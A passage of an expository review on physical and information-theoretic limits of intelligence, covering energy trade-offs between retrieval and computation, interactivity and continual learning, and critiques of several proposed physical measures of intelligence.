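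A compact model can also increase the energy used in computation, because the reasoner has to derive answers it could otherwise have looked up. Xu and Li (2025) argue in *Information Physics of Intelligence* that retrieval takes less energy on one side of a threshold and computation takes less on the other. The trade-off is real, but their thermodynamic derivation has problems. They set a constant measured in energy multiplied by time equal to kT ln 2, which is an energy. They also conclude that encoding a bit without loss must dissipate at least kT ln 2, but Bennett showed that a machine can copy a bit onto a blank register reversibly.

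### Reasoners that change what they predict

An embedded reasoner's actions affect its surroundings, so it may have to predict the effects of its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road still under construction. If the builders can see the map and are determined to make it wrong, it cannot be accurate. Rock-paper-scissors raises the same problem, because a player who can predict an opponent's move can beat it. Game theory's solution is for each player to choose at random, so that neither can predict the other's move.

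In other cases, prediction is easy but gains the agent no work. Fiderer and colleagues describe an environment that returns whatever symbol the agent sends. An agent that remembers its action can predict the next observation perfectly. But whether or not it remembers, it is exactly as uncertain about what it sends as about what it receives, so its net work is zero. In some other environments, remembering actions reduces the work the agent gains.

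Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a reasoner in a world much larger than itself should keep changing its model. They propose a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable given its past. They prove that the most interactivity an agent can achieve depends on its capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning.

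An experiment tested this with neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks produced a changing wave-like pattern that a learning predictor could follow, and sustained more interactivity when they had more layers. ReLU networks, a common nonlinear design, soon failed to produce any predictable pattern.

The need for continual learning follows from how interactivity is defined. In the practical version, interactivity is the difference between the errors of a fixed predictor and those of one that keeps learning, so it is zero if learning stops. An agent with a different goal could do well with a fixed model if the part of the world that matters to it stays the same. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the broader claim, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, as speculative. Their results also favour using more capacity when it is available, whereas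 the energy argument favours a small model.

### Theories of intelligence based on these limits

Some theories include a penalty for memory in an agent's objective. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes an embedded agent that is rewarded for improving its predictions and penalized for observation, action, computation and memory. It cites the 2012 theorem as one motivation for the memory penalty, which it describes as a penalty for maintenance. But maintaining a stable record requires no minimum energy. A maintenance penalty still makes sense for hardware that has to refresh its memory. In either case, the agent uses memory sparingly because its designer penalized memory use.

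*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) extends Landauer's bound from energy to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, and defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces per nat of information it processes irreversibly. This measure includes effects that the system triggers further away, such as a large automated process set off by a single bit. A tripwire that released a million joules towards the intended goal after one irreversible yes-or-no event would therefore score about 1.4 million joules per nat without having any model, so a high score is not evidence of prediction.

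Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, makes the related objection that Fagan's measure is based on a system's outward effects and not the quality of what it has learned. Djordjevic accepts the 2012 theorem as a reason not to count all stored information as intelligence, but says the theorem can't explain intelligent control. He regards prediction as necessary but not sufficient, and proposes measuring how much useful information a system gains per unit of work dissipated. Information is useful if it is about the future conditions that matter for the system's survival or goals.

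His example has three agents and eight rounds. In each round, one random bit determines the right action and another is irrelevant. One agent stores the relevant bit, one stores both, and one stores only the irrelevant bit.

| What the agent stores | Useful information (nats) | Assumed dissipation over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit | 0.693 | 16 kT ln 2 |
| Both bits | 0.693 | 24 kT ln 2 |
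| Irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 kT ln 2 |

Djordjevic concludes that the first agent is 50% more efficient than the second, but this follows from his assumption that the larger memory needs three erasures per round and the smaller ones two. Comparing the first and third agents is more informative, because they dissipate the same amount of energy even though the first has learned what it needs and the third has learned nothing useful. A measure of efficiency therefore also needs a goal, which Djordjevic says physics alone can't supply.

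Dittrich and Kinne rely on selection instead, arguing that a changing environment determines which compressed models last. A simple shortcut may work in one environment but need corrections in others, and they call the growing total of these corrections an "exception tax". Suppose a shortcut takes 10 nats to store plus 2 nats of corrections for each new environment, while a more general rule takes 50 nats and needs no corrections. The general rule takes less storage overall once there are more than 20 new environments. In a varied world, selection can therefore favour a model that is larger at first.

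They cite as evidence that brains and artificial neural networks often develop similar representations of images despite being built and trained very differently. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, which is that both learn from similar images, often for similar tasks. To test which explanation is right, they propose changing the range of variations the network experiences while keeping its training data and design fixed. If their account is right, networks should become more brain-like as that range gets closer to what animals encounter, even after allowing for how accurately the networks perform their original task.
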